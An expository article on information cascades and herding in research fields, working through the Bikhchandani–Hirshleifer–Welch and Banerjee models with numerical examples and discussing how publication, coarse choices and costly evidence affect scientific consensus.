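# Information cascades and herding in research communities

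## What an information cascade is, and what it would mean for a research field

An information cascade is a run of choices in which people copy those who chose before them, and would have done so whatever their own evidence showed. It can arise wherever people choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose but not why. Copying can be sensible, because earlier choices carry information and someone who ignored them would often do worse. But people who choose later learn nothing new from a copied choice.

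Research has some of these features. Scientists see which topics their colleagues work on and which claims they cite, but seldom see all the evidence behind those decisions. If a field reached agreement through a cascade, a reader who treats each member's view as an independent judgment will be too confident in the consensus.

A doctoral student choosing a topic might have run a small pilot study whose result counts mildly against an idea that some people in her field are pursuing. She then learns that two colleagues whose judgement she respects have each started a project on the idea. She does not know what persuaded them, but she reasons that each probably had evidence about as good as hers and that two such pieces outweigh one, so she starts work on the idea too. Nobody pressed her, and her reasoning is sound. A fourth researcher now sees three people working on the idea, but he learns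 nothing from the student's choice, because she would have joined whatever her pilot study had shown. Like her, he has only the first two colleagues' choices to go on. If his own evidence is no stronger than hers, he joins as well, and so does a fifth researcher, while the pilot result remains unpublished.

### The vocabulary

The pilot result is the student's private signal, evidence that one researcher has first-hand and others cannot see directly. What she infers from her colleagues' projects is social information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, uses that term for whatever people learn by observing others or talking to them. A cascade begins when social information outweighs any private signal the next person might hold. That person would make the same choice whatever their own evidence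 showed, so a researcher whose results agree with the crowd can be in a cascade too.

A herd is a broader concept than a cascade. It is any state in which everyone acts alike from some point on, for whatever reason. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, trace herds in financial markets to three sources: payoffs may depend on what others do, as in a bank run; managers may be protecting their reputations; or investors may be learning from one another, which can lead to cascades. A herd can also form because the evidence is good and everybody has seen it. Not every cascade produces a herd, because if a choice loses value as more people make it, a long run of adopters can put the next person off. A crowded research topic might well work like that.

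Deference means adopting a view because someone else holds it. It comes in degrees. A researcher who gives her colleagues' views some weight, but would still change course on strong results of her own, is deferring without being in a cascade. To say how much of a belief rests on deference, we need a term for what a person would believe if she gave no weight to other people's opinions. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, calls this her independent impression. It can draw on other people's reasons, as far as she knows them, but not on the mere fact that they hold the opinion. The student's independent impression therefore includes every published argument she has read and assessed for herself, as well as her private signal. The reference entry *independent impression* notes that other writers drew the same distinction on their own, including Gregory Lewis, who separated "credence by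 my lights" from "credence all things considered".

Judging only by her own evidence, the student thinks the idea is probably wrong. When she takes everything into account, she thinks it is probably right, and she works on it. A colleague would find out about the pilot study by asking for her first opinion, but not by looking only at her choice of topic.

### Where the theory came from

Three papers published in 1992 introduced the theory. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, found the existing explanations of conformity incomplete. These were that groups may punish deviants, that a choice may become more useful as others make it, that people may simply like to conform, and that early choosers may explain the benefits to later ones. The first three can explain why a group settles on something bad,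 but they imply that conformity grows stronger as more people join. The fourth doesn't explain error, because free and credible communication should lead people to the right answer. None of the four explains why mass behaviour sometimes reverses after a small shock. The paper's examples of such reversals include attitudes to unmarried couples living together and the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently described much the same mechanism and emphasised the harm it does, which he called the "herd externality". Each person who joins the crowd withholds her evidence from everyone behind her. One of his motivating examples was academics who choose a topic because it is "hot". Welch (1992), in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, studied newly issued shares, where later investors watch whether earlier ones buy, and predicted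 that such offerings would succeed or fail quickly.

### What counts as an action in research

In the simplest models, an "action" is a choice between adopting something and rejecting it. Choosing a research topic fits this description most easily. The choice is public by the time a grant or first paper appears, and the private signal might be a pilot study, a failed replication or a suspicion from handling the data.

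Citing a claim as settled is also an action. A reader who sees the citation can't tell whether the writer checked the original study or took the claim from the last paper that cited it. Bikhchandani and colleagues made a similar point when they wrote that the adoption of a scientific theory can cascade. They argued that few people, even among physicists, can carefully examine the evidence for every major theory, so most have to accept the verdicts of others without the arguments behind them. They therefore expected a theory's success to depend on the reputation of its early supporters. The idea is interesting but only a conjecture, since the passage is a single paragraph, its main example is the belief that the earth is round, and it offers no data on any scientific field.

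Their paper opens with a better academic example. A journal rejects a manuscript, and the referee at a second journal hears of the rejection. Because this referee cannot judge quality perfectly, they lean towards rejecting it too. The third referee then hears of two rejections. Only a cascade of rejection can form, because a single acceptance ends the process, and the authors seriously ask whether a good paper can become unpublishable.

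Adopting a framework, meaning a shared set of concepts and questions, may have larger effects than choosing a topic, because a framework shapes which evidence people collect afterward. It is also harder to diagnose as a cascade. A common vocabulary becomes more useful as more colleagues use it, so a field can converge on one for good practical reasons without anyone having concluded anything about whether it is right.

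People can also copy publicly stated opinions, such as forecasts, and the result is a belief cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey that when people can adjust a choice finely to fit their evidence, each choice generally reveals a little of that evidence, and a cascade need not form. Cascades are more likely when the choices are coarse. A researcher who forecasts a date two years later than her colleagues' reveals some of her evidence. If she can only say "soon" or "not soon", and says "soon" like everyone else, her colleagues don't learn her reasons for thinking it might take longer.

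Scientists also publish their evidence, which diners and investors do not, so a research field is never as opaque as the settings in these models. The theory applies to what colleagues don't see: experiments nobody wrote up, doubts left out of the discussion section, and published evidence they could read but don't.

### Why agreement becomes weak evidence

An idea that spread by cascade may well be true. In the basic model, the crowd settles on the right answer more often than the wrong one, and a person who joins it is slightly more likely, on average, to be right than if she trusted only her private signal. Most people who correctly believe that the earth is round took someone's word for it.

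A cascade makes agreement weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose fifty researchers accept a claim. If each of them tested it separately and would have reported a failure, their agreement is strong evidence. If two of them tested it and the other forty-eight followed, the agreement is worth only two tests, or somewhat less if the second researcher relied on the first. Counting the researchers who accept the claim doesn't distinguish between these cases.

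Banerjee illustrates how bad the loss can be with an example he credits to a referee. A hundred people choose one by one between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion very slightly favours A. Ninety-nine people have private signals that B is better, all of equal quality, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's signal, which cancels her own, so she follows general opinion and also goes to A. The third person knows that the second would have chosen A whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is therefore in the same position as she was and goes to A, as does everyone after him. All hundred eat at A, although their combined evidence would have made it practically certain that B was better. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have known of one signal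 for A and two for B, including his own. He would have gone to B, and the rest would have followed.

The example is deliberately extreme. It shows that people acting reasonably can already have the evidence that would correct their group's mistake.

Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the basic model with one in which each person sees her predecessors' signals as well as their choices. Everyone ends up behaving alike in this version too, but they converge on the correct choice, because every signal is added to the common pool even when the person who received it follows the majority. An outsider therefore can't tell from the consensus alone which process produced it. She has to find out how many people examined the evidence for themselves, and whether they would have spoken up if it had pointed the other way.

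### Fragile in theory, durable in practice

A cascade rests on very little evidence, so a single new public result, no stronger than one researcher's private signal, can make people use their own evidence again. Theorists call this fragility. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that in the basic model, even a public signal slightly weaker than a private one can do this. It only has to offset the last informative choice before the cascade began, no matter how many people have joined since. In a research field, if the student published her pilot study, the next researcher to choose a topic might start weighing his own results again.

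Yet a medical example in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this. For decades, surgeons more or less routinely removed the tonsils of millions of children, with no controlled studies to support the practice. While the operation was still common, a committee of Britain's Medical Research Council described it as a "routine prophylactic ritual for no particular reason". In 1938 the rate of operations in some parts of England was half the national average and in others three times the average, and only variation in "medical opinion" could account for the difference. Separate cascades would produce local habits like these, with no medical basis. But the practice lasted for decades despite the committee's criticism, so it does not look like something that a small piece of public information could end.

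The corresponding condition in a research field is lock-in, in which an idea persists even though the evidence available to the field's members would overturn it if they pooled it. Since cascades break so easily, it is unclear how lock-in can happen at all.

A fragile cascade can last a long time, partly because, in the basic model, it continues forever, right or wrong, unless outside information arrives. Bikhchandani and colleagues report a similar argument by Daughety and Reinganum about American courts. Appeal courts that follow one another into a mistaken precedent may keep following it for years, because it would take a Supreme Court ruling to overturn it, and the Supreme Court rarely reviews questions on which the lower courts agree.

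At first sight, that explanation applies poorly to research. Courts wait for cases to reach them, whereas researchers' job is to produce new public results. If weak ideas survive in a research field, either the results that would expose them are not appearing, or they appear and don't change anyone's mind.

Some results may never appear. The 1992 paper points out that when collecting evidence takes effort, people do it only until a cascade starts. Once the student has joined the project, she has little reason to repeat her pilot study. Outcome feedback, meaning observable results that show whether an idea was right, may also come too late or be too hard to interpret. In Banerjee's model, nobody tests the options until everyone has chosen. A surgeon in the 1930s saw his patients after the operation, but a child whose sore throats stopped might have outgrown them anyway. Researchers who study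 events decades away get less feedback than he did.

The other possibility is that more than a cascade held the field together. Bikhchandani and colleagues expected real cases to mix cascades with sanctions, shared payoffs and a preference for conformity. These other forces, like concern for reputation or career, can keep people committed to an idea after the evidence has turned against it. In a pure cascade, one careful contrary result, made public, has a fair chance of getting people to think for themselves again. But researchers who stay with an idea because their grants, vocabulary and standing depend on it can accept that the same result is sound and carry on.

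## Working through the basic model with numbers

Working through the basic model by hand is the easiest way to see how little evidence a consensus can rest on. Bikhchandani and colleagues built their 1992 version around one yes-or-no decision. In research terms, an idea is either good or bad, equally likely at the outset, and researchers decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each has one private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is right with a probability p of more than one half. The signals are independent in the sense that if we already know whether the idea is good, learning one researcher's signal doesn't help us predict another's.

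A researcher gains as much from adopting a good idea as she loses from adopting a bad one, so she adopts an idea if she thinks it is more likely good than bad. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she tosses a fair coin. Everyone sees all the earlier decisions and their order, but nobody sees anyone else's signal. Everyone also knows that the others reason the same way.

With p = 0.6, each signal is weak, perhaps a pilot study that points the right way three times in five. A favourable signal multiplies the odds that the idea is good by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5, and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. A favourable and an unfavourable signal therefore cancel, and the combined effect of several signals depends only on the difference between the number of each kind.

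### Researchers one to five

Researcher 1 has only her own signal. She adopts if it is favourable and rejects if it isn't, so anyone watching can infer her signal from her decision.

Suppose Researcher 1 adopts. If Researcher 2 also has a favourable signal, he adopts too. If his signal is unfavourable, it cancels hers and he tosses a coin. His adoption is weaker evidence than hers because he may have adopted against his own signal.

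Researcher 3 sees two adoptions. If the idea is good, the chance of seeing them is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48. If it is bad, the chance is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28. Before she considers her own signal, she puts the probability that the idea is good at 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or 63%. A favourable signal would raise this to 72%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 53%. Both are above one half, so she adopts either way. She is in a cascade, and nobody can infer her signal from what she does.

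Researcher 4 learns nothing from Researcher 3's decision, so he also starts from 63% and adopts regardless of his signal. Researcher 5 and everyone after her do the same. By the same reasoning, two rejections at the start would have produced a cascade of rejection.

If Researcher 1 adopts and Researcher 2 rejects, everyone can tell that their signals conflicted, because Researcher 2 would never have rejected with a favourable signal. The two signals cancel, so Researcher 3 has only her own signal to go on, as Researcher 1 did. Researcher 4 is then in Researcher 2's position. Researcher 5 copies Researchers 3 and 4 if they agreed, and follows her own signal if they didn't.

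A researcher needs to know only the lead, which is the number of past adoptions minus the number of past rejections. When the lead is zero, she follows her own signal. When it is one, she adopts if her signal is favourable and tosses a coin if it is unfavourable. A lead of two means that one earlier researcher certainly had a favourable signal and a second probably did. An unfavourable signal cancels the certain one but not the probable one, so the next researcher adopts whatever her signal, and so does everyone after her.

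This exact threshold depends on having only two possible signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that with a wider range of signals, two matching decisions don't necessarily start a cascade, although fairly modest evidence can still start one.

### How soon a cascade begins and how often it is right

We can find the chance of a cascade by taking the researchers in pairs. A pair fails to start one only if one member adopts and the other rejects. Suppose the idea is good. For Researcher 1 to adopt and Researcher 2 to reject, she needs a favourable signal (probability p), he needs an unfavourable one (1 − p), and his coin has to come down on the side of rejection (one half). The chance of all this is p(1 − p)/2. A rejection followed by an adoption is equally likely, so the chance of a split is p(1 − p). A bad idea gives the same answer. After a split the next pair starts afresh,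 so the chance that no cascade has begun after 2k choices is

(p(1 − p))ᵏ

With p = 0.6, the chance that no cascade has begun is 24% after two choices and just under 6% after four. A cascade takes 2.6 choices to begin on average. Even if the signals are barely better than guesses, the chance that ten people decide without starting a cascade is less than 0.1%, according to the 1992 paper.

To find out how often the cascade is correct, suppose again that the idea is good. Researcher 1 adopts with probability p. Researcher 2 then adopts if his signal is favourable, or if it is unfavourable and the coin favours adoption, which together have probability p + (1 − p)/2, or (p + 1)/2. A pair therefore starts a correct cascade with probability p(p + 1)/2, which is 48% in our example. It starts a wrong one 28% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the next pair faces the same odds. The chance that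 the eventual cascade is correct is the chance that a pair starts a correct one, divided by the chance that it starts any cascade at all:

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

This comes to 0.48/0.76, or 63%. Researcher 3 assigned the same probability after seeing two adoptions, because she correctly judged how much to trust them.

A researcher who ignored everyone else would be right 60% of the time, so watching colleagues adds only three percentage points. The table shows how the result changes with signal quality. The last column gives the improvement over relying on one's own signal as a fraction of the improvement that certainty would bring.

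| Chance that one signal is right | Cascade begun after two choices | Eventual cascade is correct | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% | 57% | 4% |
| 60% | 76% | 63% | 8% |
| 70% | 79% | 75% | 18% |
| 80% | 84% | 86% | 29% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% | 40% |

Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the share never reaches one half. It is smallest where the signals are weakest, so a field with poor evidence gains almost nothing when its members watch each other's choices, even though it has the most to gain from combining what they know.

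Pooling the signals would do much better. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters, each more likely right than wrong, becomes more reliable as the group grows. Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, calculates this for jurors who are each right 60% of the time. A majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 84.6% of the time. With 101 signals, the majority is right about 98% of the time. So three researchers who voted without seeing each other's ballots would do slightly better than a field of any size in which people decide in turn and watch one another.

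The 98% is optimistic for a real field because it requires independent errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake, because they may share misleading evidence, concepts or methods. For example, 101 researchers who analyse the same flawed dataset do not have 101 independent signals. But the gap between 63% and 98% is wide enough that pooling could lose much of its advantage and still be much more accurate.

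In the revised version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues use the name "Two-Signal Principle" for the limit on what a cascade can absorb. Under suitable conditions, the decisions that everyone can see never reflect more than two signals of the strongest possible kind. They could reflect more only if someone acted on her own signal when the earlier decisions already outweighed it, which a researcher who wants to be right won't do.

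The revised survey also changes the rule for ties. An undecided researcher follows his own signal instead of tossing a coin, so Researcher 2's decision always reveals his signal. The chance of a correct cascade becomes p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is 69% in our example. Cascades also tend to start later, with only a 52% chance that one has begun after two choices. Researcher 2 does no better or worse under this rule, because when he is undecided he thinks both options equally likely to be right, so the six-percentage-point gain goes to the researchers after him.

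### The same four signals in two orders

Suppose four researchers have two favourable signals and two unfavourable ones between them. If they compared notes, they would find the evidence evenly balanced.

If the favourable signals come first, Researchers 1 and 2 adopt the idea, Researchers 3 and 4 copy them despite their own unfavourable signals, and everyone after them adopts it too. If the unfavourable signals come first, Researchers 1 and 2 reject the idea, the other two copy them, and the whole field rejects it. Neither outcome depends on a coin toss. A historian of the field would find unanimity in both cases and might look for merits or defects in the idea to explain it, although the evidence was the same and only its order differed.

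When the signals alternate, the outcome depends on both the coin and their order. If they arrive as favourable, unfavourable, favourable, unfavourable, then within the four choices an adoption cascade starts three times out of four and a rejection cascade cannot start.

The first signal strongly affects the outcome. If the idea is good and Researcher 1's signal is favourable, the field adopts it 93% of the time. If the idea is good but her signal is unfavourable, the field adopts it only 19% of the time. If the idea is bad but her signal is favourable, the field adopts it 81% of the time. Researcher 1 knows no more than anyone else, but she is the only one whose decision always reveals a signal.

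### When the first researcher is slightly better informed

A fashion leader is someone whose choice others copy at once because they think their evidence is worse than hers. The advantage can be tiny. Suppose Researcher 1's signal is right 60.1% of the time and everyone else's is right 60% of the time. If she adopts and Researcher 2's signal is unfavourable, her signal slightly outweighs his. He puts the chance that the idea is good at just over 50%, and adopts. He would also have adopted with a favourable signal, so the cascade begins with him, one place earlier than before.

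Researcher 3 knows that Researcher 2 would have copied Researcher 1 whatever his own signal was, so she learns nothing from his decision. She has only Researcher 1's signal to weigh against her own, and because Researcher 1's is slightly more accurate, she follows it too. Everyone after her does the same. The entire field now relies on one signal, and its eventual accuracy drops from 63% to about 60%, even though Researcher 1 is better informed than before and nobody is worse informed.

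The result depends on where the slightly better-informed researcher stands in the sequence. If it is Researcher 2, he follows his own signal when it conflicts with Researcher 1's decision, instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him can then infer both signals, and the field's eventual accuracy rises to about 66%. It also rises to about 66% if Researcher 1 is slightly *less* well informed than the rest, for the same reason. This agrees with a general result in the 1992 paper that everyone from the third person on is better off when the first person's signal is slightly worse than theirs than when it is slightly better.

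Copying a much better informed leader helps the field. If her signal is right 80% of the time, a field that copies her is also right 80% of the time. In our example, copying her hurts the field only if her accuracy is between 60% and 63%.

This range is narrow, and Bikhchandani and colleagues concede that it is often unrealistic for the first person to determine everyone else's choice. They expect that, more generally, early people have disproportionate influence. But they also give a reason to expect well-informed people to go first. If everyone can wait to see what others do, the person with the best evidence gains least from waiting. In research, that might be the head of an established laboratory, whose choice of topic younger colleagues see before choosing their own.

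The survey recounts that, according to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges gave their opinions before hearing those of their elders.

Early public information can lower accuracy just as a fashion leader does. Suppose that before anyone decides, a preprint appears whose conclusion is right 60.1% of the time. Now even Researcher 1 ignores her own signal, and the field's accuracy is again about 60% instead of 63%. Researchers start with more information but stop adding to it sooner. In the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call this the "principle of countervailing adjustment". It describes a tendency, and a sufficiently accurate preprint would still improve the field's accuracy.

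Their 1992 paper applies the idea to health advice. Early reports that oat bran lowered cholesterol set off a sudden fad, which ended when a new study contradicted them. A later study found that oat bran was moderately effective. They suggest that publicising sketchy findings early may do more harm than good. Once a cascade is under way, this risk disappears, because people's decisions no longer convey any information and a new public result can only add to what the field knows.

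### What one contrary result does

After two adoptions, Researcher 3 put the chance that the idea was good at 63%. If twenty more people adopt it, the next researcher still puts the chance at 63%, because none of those twenty adoptions reveals the adopter's signal. Treating even twenty of the adoptions as independent favourable signals, a mistake known as naive inference, would put the chance above 99.9%.

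Suppose someone publishes a single contrary result that is as reliable as one private signal. Belief falls from 63% to 53%. If the next researcher's own signal is favourable, her belief returns to 63% and she adopts. If it is unfavourable, her belief falls to 43% and she rejects. Her decision depends on her signal again, so the people after her can infer the signal from it. Even a public result that is right only 54% of the time would be enough to break the cascade in this way.

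However, a contrary result can break a cascade without reversing it. Belief stands at 53% after the contrary result, so the idea keeps a small advantage. The next adoption restarts the old cascade, whereas a cascade of rejection takes two rejections in a row. Even if the idea is bad, the field returns to adopting it 53% of the time and turns against it 47% of the time. So when a field carries on after a sound contrary result, its members have not necessarily ignored it. They may have taken it fully into account and gone back to relying on their own evidence, which happened to mislead them.

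Repeated public results are more dependable than a single one. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often a field ends up in the correct cascade when a thousand people decide in turn, each with a signal that is right 75% of the time, and public results appear at random. With no public results, it does so 81% of the time. An average of one result per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. If results keep appearing indefinitely, people eventually settle on the correct choice.

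A cascade can also break without any new evidence about the idea if people suspect that circumstances have changed. A method that was impractical ten years ago may be useful now because computers are faster. In the 1992 paper's example, each signal is right 90% of the time, and just before the 101st person decides, there is a 10% chance that the idea's quality is redrawn at random. The new draw matches the old one half the time, so the right choice changes only 5% of the time. Yet the crowd reverses more than 9% of the time, because the possibility of a change makes people consult their own signals again, and some of those signals are wrong.

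This effect is less general than the example suggests. If signals are right only 60% of the time, a 10% chance of a fresh draw isn't enough to break the cascade. The chance must exceed 24%, because an unfavourable private signal carries little weight in such a field, even against a cascade that people trust only slightly.

### The information externality

Researcher 3, who sees two adoptions, is right 63% of the time if she copies them and 60% of the time if she follows her own signal. If she cares only about being right, copying is the better choice.

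Suppose she follows her own signal anyway, and everyone knows that she does. She loses three percentage points of accuracy, but everyone after her learns a third signal. If it is favourable, the cascade continues with more evidence behind it. If it is unfavourable, belief falls to 53%, as it did after the public result, and Researcher 4's signal counts too. Averaged over both cases, the field's eventual accuracy rises from 63% to 68%. With a hundred researchers still to come, that would mean about five more correct decisions.

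She has no reason to make it, because the whole benefit goes to other people. An externality is an effect on others that the person choosing doesn't take into account, and Bikhchandani and colleagues call this one an information externality. They treat it as a more general problem than cascades. In many models where the available actions are varied enough to prevent a complete cascade, people still choose for their own purposes and not to inform their successors, so learning is slower than it would be if they shared their signals.

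People who overrate their own evidence can partly make up for this. The survey describes work by Bernardo and Welch in which occasional overconfident "entrepreneurs" trust their own signals when they ought to follow the crowd, and so reveal information that would have stayed hidden if they had copied. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) adds that modest overconfidence does not rule out a wrong cascade. The crowd is certain to learn the truth eventually only if some people are so overconfident that they disregard everyone before them. Bernardo and Welch's simulations suggest that such people should make up a vanishingly small share of the group, because they make worse choices for themselves than the people who copy, and a group with too many of them wastes much of what it has already learned.

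## Checking whether research meets the model's assumptions

The basic model assumes that people choose between two options and see every earlier choice, but not the reasons for it. It also assumes that each person gets weak evidence without work or expense, and that no one learns how earlier choices turned out. No research field meets all of these assumptions exactly. Some of the differences protect a field from cascades, but others that look protective do little.

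### Reasons that colleagues could read

The most obvious difference from the model is that researchers publish their reasons, which ought to let a field pool its evidence. In a close parallel, Talley's *Precedential Cascades* considered judges who follow earlier rulings whatever the facts of the case before them. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, Talley argued that such cascades require very restrictive conditions, partly because judges explain their rulings in written opinions. A research paper usually contains more of the evidence than a judicial opinion does, so this argument should apply even more strongly to science.

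Partial explanations do not always prevent wrong cascades, though. The survey describes a version of the basic model in which each person also sees the private signal of the person immediately before her. Wrong cascades still form, and some last forever, because seeing one extra signal is much like having a better signal of one's own, and earlier choices can eventually outweigh that too. Listeners at a talk are in a similar position when the researcher gives one or two of her reasons but leaves out those she took from other people.

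Reading also takes time. Suppose each person could pay a small fee to find out exactly how confident a predecessor was, including everything the predecessor had learned from others. Wrong cascades would still occur, because once earlier people are probably right, the information is so unlikely to change anyone's decision that it isn't worth the fee. A paper may be free to download, but checking its methods might take a day and reanalysing its data a month.

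Bikhchandani and colleagues model belief cascades by limiting what people pass on. Each person uses her own signal and the reports she has heard to calculate the probability that a claim is true. She reports "true" if the probability is above one half and "false" if it is below. If there are only two possible signals and everyone hears all the earlier reports, this is the basic model with statements in place of adoptions.

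In the earlier example, four researchers each have a signal that is right 60% of the time. The first two signals are favourable and the last two are unfavourable. If the researchers report probabilities in turn, they say 60%, 69%, 60% and 50%, and a fifth researcher can tell that the evidence is balanced. If they can say only "true" or "false", all four say "true", just as all four adopted the idea.

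The survey suggests that scientific claims may spread in this way, because scholars often rely on later descriptions of a finding instead of reading the original. It cites Greenberg's study of citation chains in medicine, but treats the existence of belief cascades as an open empirical question. The suggestion is most plausible for claims peripheral to a paper's subject, where an author wants a citation and has little reason to check it, and much less plausible for the claim the paper tests.

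These models also leave out the fact that published evidence remains available. In the basic model, a signal that nobody acted on is lost, but in a scientific literature a single reader can go back to the original evidence and publish what she finds. Publishing may therefore do more to make wrong cascades easier to end than to prevent them.

### Coarse and fine choices

Banerjee gives an example in which finely adjustable choices prevent herding altogether. People take turns estimating the average of a bell-shaped distribution. Each receives one random draw from it and announces a best guess based on that draw and the earlier guesses. Others can work out each draw from the guess, so the guesses converge on the true average. Successive published estimates of a physical constant might work like this, provided readers can tell how much each estimate depends on earlier ones.

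Lee showed in 1993 that this protection disappears when the options are discrete. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' account of his result, a wrong cascade is then always possible. Adding a few options can even make matters worse. In one of the survey's examples, a claim is either true (1) or false (0). Each person names a number, and her loss is the square of its distance from the truth. Her signal is right 70% of the time. If she can name only 0 or 1, she follows her signal, and her expected loss is 0.3. If she can also name ½, she names it whatever her signal is, because her loss is then only 0.25. Nobody learns anything from her answer, so everyone after her gives the same one. A field whose members all say that "more research is needed" might be in such a cascade.

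With five evenly spaced options, she would name ¼ or ¾, and her answer would reveal her signal again. The typical error of the eventual consensus falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Weak signals need a much finer scale. If each signal is right 51% of the time, 49 options are no better than three, because 51% is closer to 50% than to the next option, about 52%.

Research involves both graded and all-or-nothing choices. A large laboratory can put a tenth of its budget into an idea, but a doctoral student usually writes one thesis, and a funder accepts or rejects a proposal. Banerjee expected that people would reveal more of what they know if they could vary the size of their investment, though he pointed out that machines come in only a few sizes. Colleagues also have to be able to see how much was invested. If they know only that a laboratory "works on" an idea, they can't tell whether it has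 committed a tenth of its budget or all of it.

### One right answer among many

People herd in Banerjee's main model even though it has infinitely many options, because a choice that is close to the right one earns nothing. The options are the points on a line from 0 to 1. Exactly one is right, and at the start, every point is equally likely to be that one. Everyone who chooses the right point gets the same reward, and everyone else gets nothing.

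Each person has a signal with probability α and otherwise has no information. A signal is a single point, which is right with probability β and otherwise random, and its owner can't tell which. People choose in a random order. They see the earlier choices, but not whether the people who made them had signals. If two people's signals match, that point must be right, because the chance of two random points coinciding is zero.

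Banerjee's tie-breaking rules minimize herding. Someone who has no signal and no informed choice to copy picks 0, which in effect shows everyone that she knows nothing. Someone who finds her own signal and another person's choice equally credible follows her signal. Someone without a signal who finds several earlier choices equally credible picks the highest-numbered option among them.

Suppose the first person has a signal and chooses 0.3. If the second person has no signal, he copies her. If he has one, it is as likely to be right as hers, so he follows it. Suppose he also chooses 0.3, and the third person has a signal for 0.8. She knows that the first person had a signal, since otherwise that person would have chosen 0. The second person either had no signal or had his own signal for 0.3, and two signals can match only if they are right. The possibility that they matched makes 0.3 more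 likely than 0.8. If α and β are both one half, the probability is 3/7 that 0.3 is right, 2/7 that 0.8 is right and 2/7 that neither is. She therefore chooses 0.3 despite her signal, and so does everyone after her, unless somebody's signal matches an option that someone has already chosen.

The herd starts when a person without a signal copies someone who had one. For the right option never to be chosen, the first informed person must be wrong, and an uninformed person must then arrive before anyone with a correct signal. The probability of this is

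(1 − β) × (1 − α)/(1 − α + αβ)

When α and β are both one half, the probability that no one finds the right option is one third, however large the population. If signals are right only one time in ten and α is still one half, it rises to 82%. If people couldn't see each other's choices, someone in a large enough population would almost certainly find the right option. Someone would also find it if everyone had a signal, because the formula then gives zero. In this model, the search ends early because uninformed people have to choose something, and their choices look like support.

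New doctoral students choosing a research programme are in a similar position. They often must commit before they have any evidence of their own, and each one who joins a programme makes it look a little more promising. The model fits best where one answer is right and similar answers are worthless, as in a search for the gene behind an inherited disease. It fits less well where a mistaken programme still produces useful results. Banerjee acknowledges that he leaves out options that are close to the best one and nearly as good. Two matching signals are also weaker evidence in practice than in the model, because researchers' errors are not always independent.

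If even one person tried the right option before the herd formed, a later person whose signal indicates the same option knows it must be right, and the rest follow him. The error is permanent only if nobody tried the right option before the herd formed.

Banerjee also considers an extra reward for the first person to find the right option, which he thinks is a plausible description of academia. An informed person then needs to see more followers before she gives up her own option. With α and β still at one half, each additional follower multiplies the odds that the popular option is right, rather than hers, by 1.5. She joins once three people have chosen the popular option if the first finder earns twice as much as later ones, and once seven have if the first finder earns ten times as much. Credit for originality therefore delays a herd, but it would have to be very large to prevent one.

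### Occasional strong evidence

In the basic model, no one's evidence can be more than moderately convincing. If, for example, no one's evidence can change the odds by more than a factor of three, it can't change their decision once earlier choices have pushed the odds beyond 3 to 1. Smith and Sørensen (2000), whose results Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise, showed that without such a limit, someone will eventually have evidence strong enough to go against the crowd, and in the long run the field will settle on the right answer.

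One of the survey's examples sets no limit on how strong a signal can be as evidence. Signals can be any number from 0 to 1, with high numbers more common if an idea is good and low numbers more common if it is bad. Suppose earlier choices have put the odds at 20 to 1 in favour of an idea that is actually bad. About 9% of researchers would still have a signal low enough to make them reject it. If the idea were good, only about 0.2% would. A rejection is therefore about 41 times as likely if the idea is bad, and a single rejection moves the odds from 20 to 1 in favour to about 2 to 1 against.

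Mathematics comes close to this ideal, because one valid counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture. A field that has only small, noisy studies, or that makes claims about the distant future, may never produce evidence that conclusive.

The result also concerns the long run, and learning can be so slow that an observer could not distinguish it from a permanent mistake. In some cases the expected time until the last wrong choice is infinite, even though the crowd is certain to be right eventually.

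The result is also difficult to apply to research because a real dissenter may simply be overconfident. In the model, everyone knows that a dissenter must have strong evidence, because someone with weak evidence would have followed the crowd. In a real field, a dissenter's colleagues have to look at her evidence to find out whether it is strong, and many may not bother.

### Evidence that takes work

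Strong evidence and finely graded choices both protect a field less when collecting evidence takes money or effort. In the basic model, even a tiny cost changes the outcome. Suppose Researcher 1 pays for a signal and adopts the idea. If Researcher 2 also paid, a favourable signal would confirm her choice, and an unfavourable one would leave him undecided, so copying her would be no worse than rejecting the idea. Since neither result could improve his decision, he doesn't pay. Neither does anyone after him, and the whole field relies on Researcher 1's signal. If signals are right 60% of the time, the field is also right 60% of the time, compared with 63% when signals are free.

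According to the survey, Burguet and Vives found a similar problem in a much more favourable setting. People could choose how much evidence to collect, and their choices revealed all of it. But each person had less to gain from new evidence than the one before, because more was already known. People became certain only if small amounts of evidence cost almost nothing. If even the smallest useful study has a substantial cost, people stop collecting evidence while some doubt remains. Their conclusions may be fairly accurate by then, so stopping is not always a serious failure.

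Copying can also leave people worse informed than working alone. Suppose later researchers know Researcher 1's choice only from a summary that is wrong 10% of the time. Anyone who relies on the summary is right 58% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who collects her own signal. If the extra two percentage points don't justify collecting a signal, everyone relies on the summary. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people who go against the majority in such a field make better decisions on average because they have looked at the evidence directly, whereas in the basic model conformists tend to be better informed.

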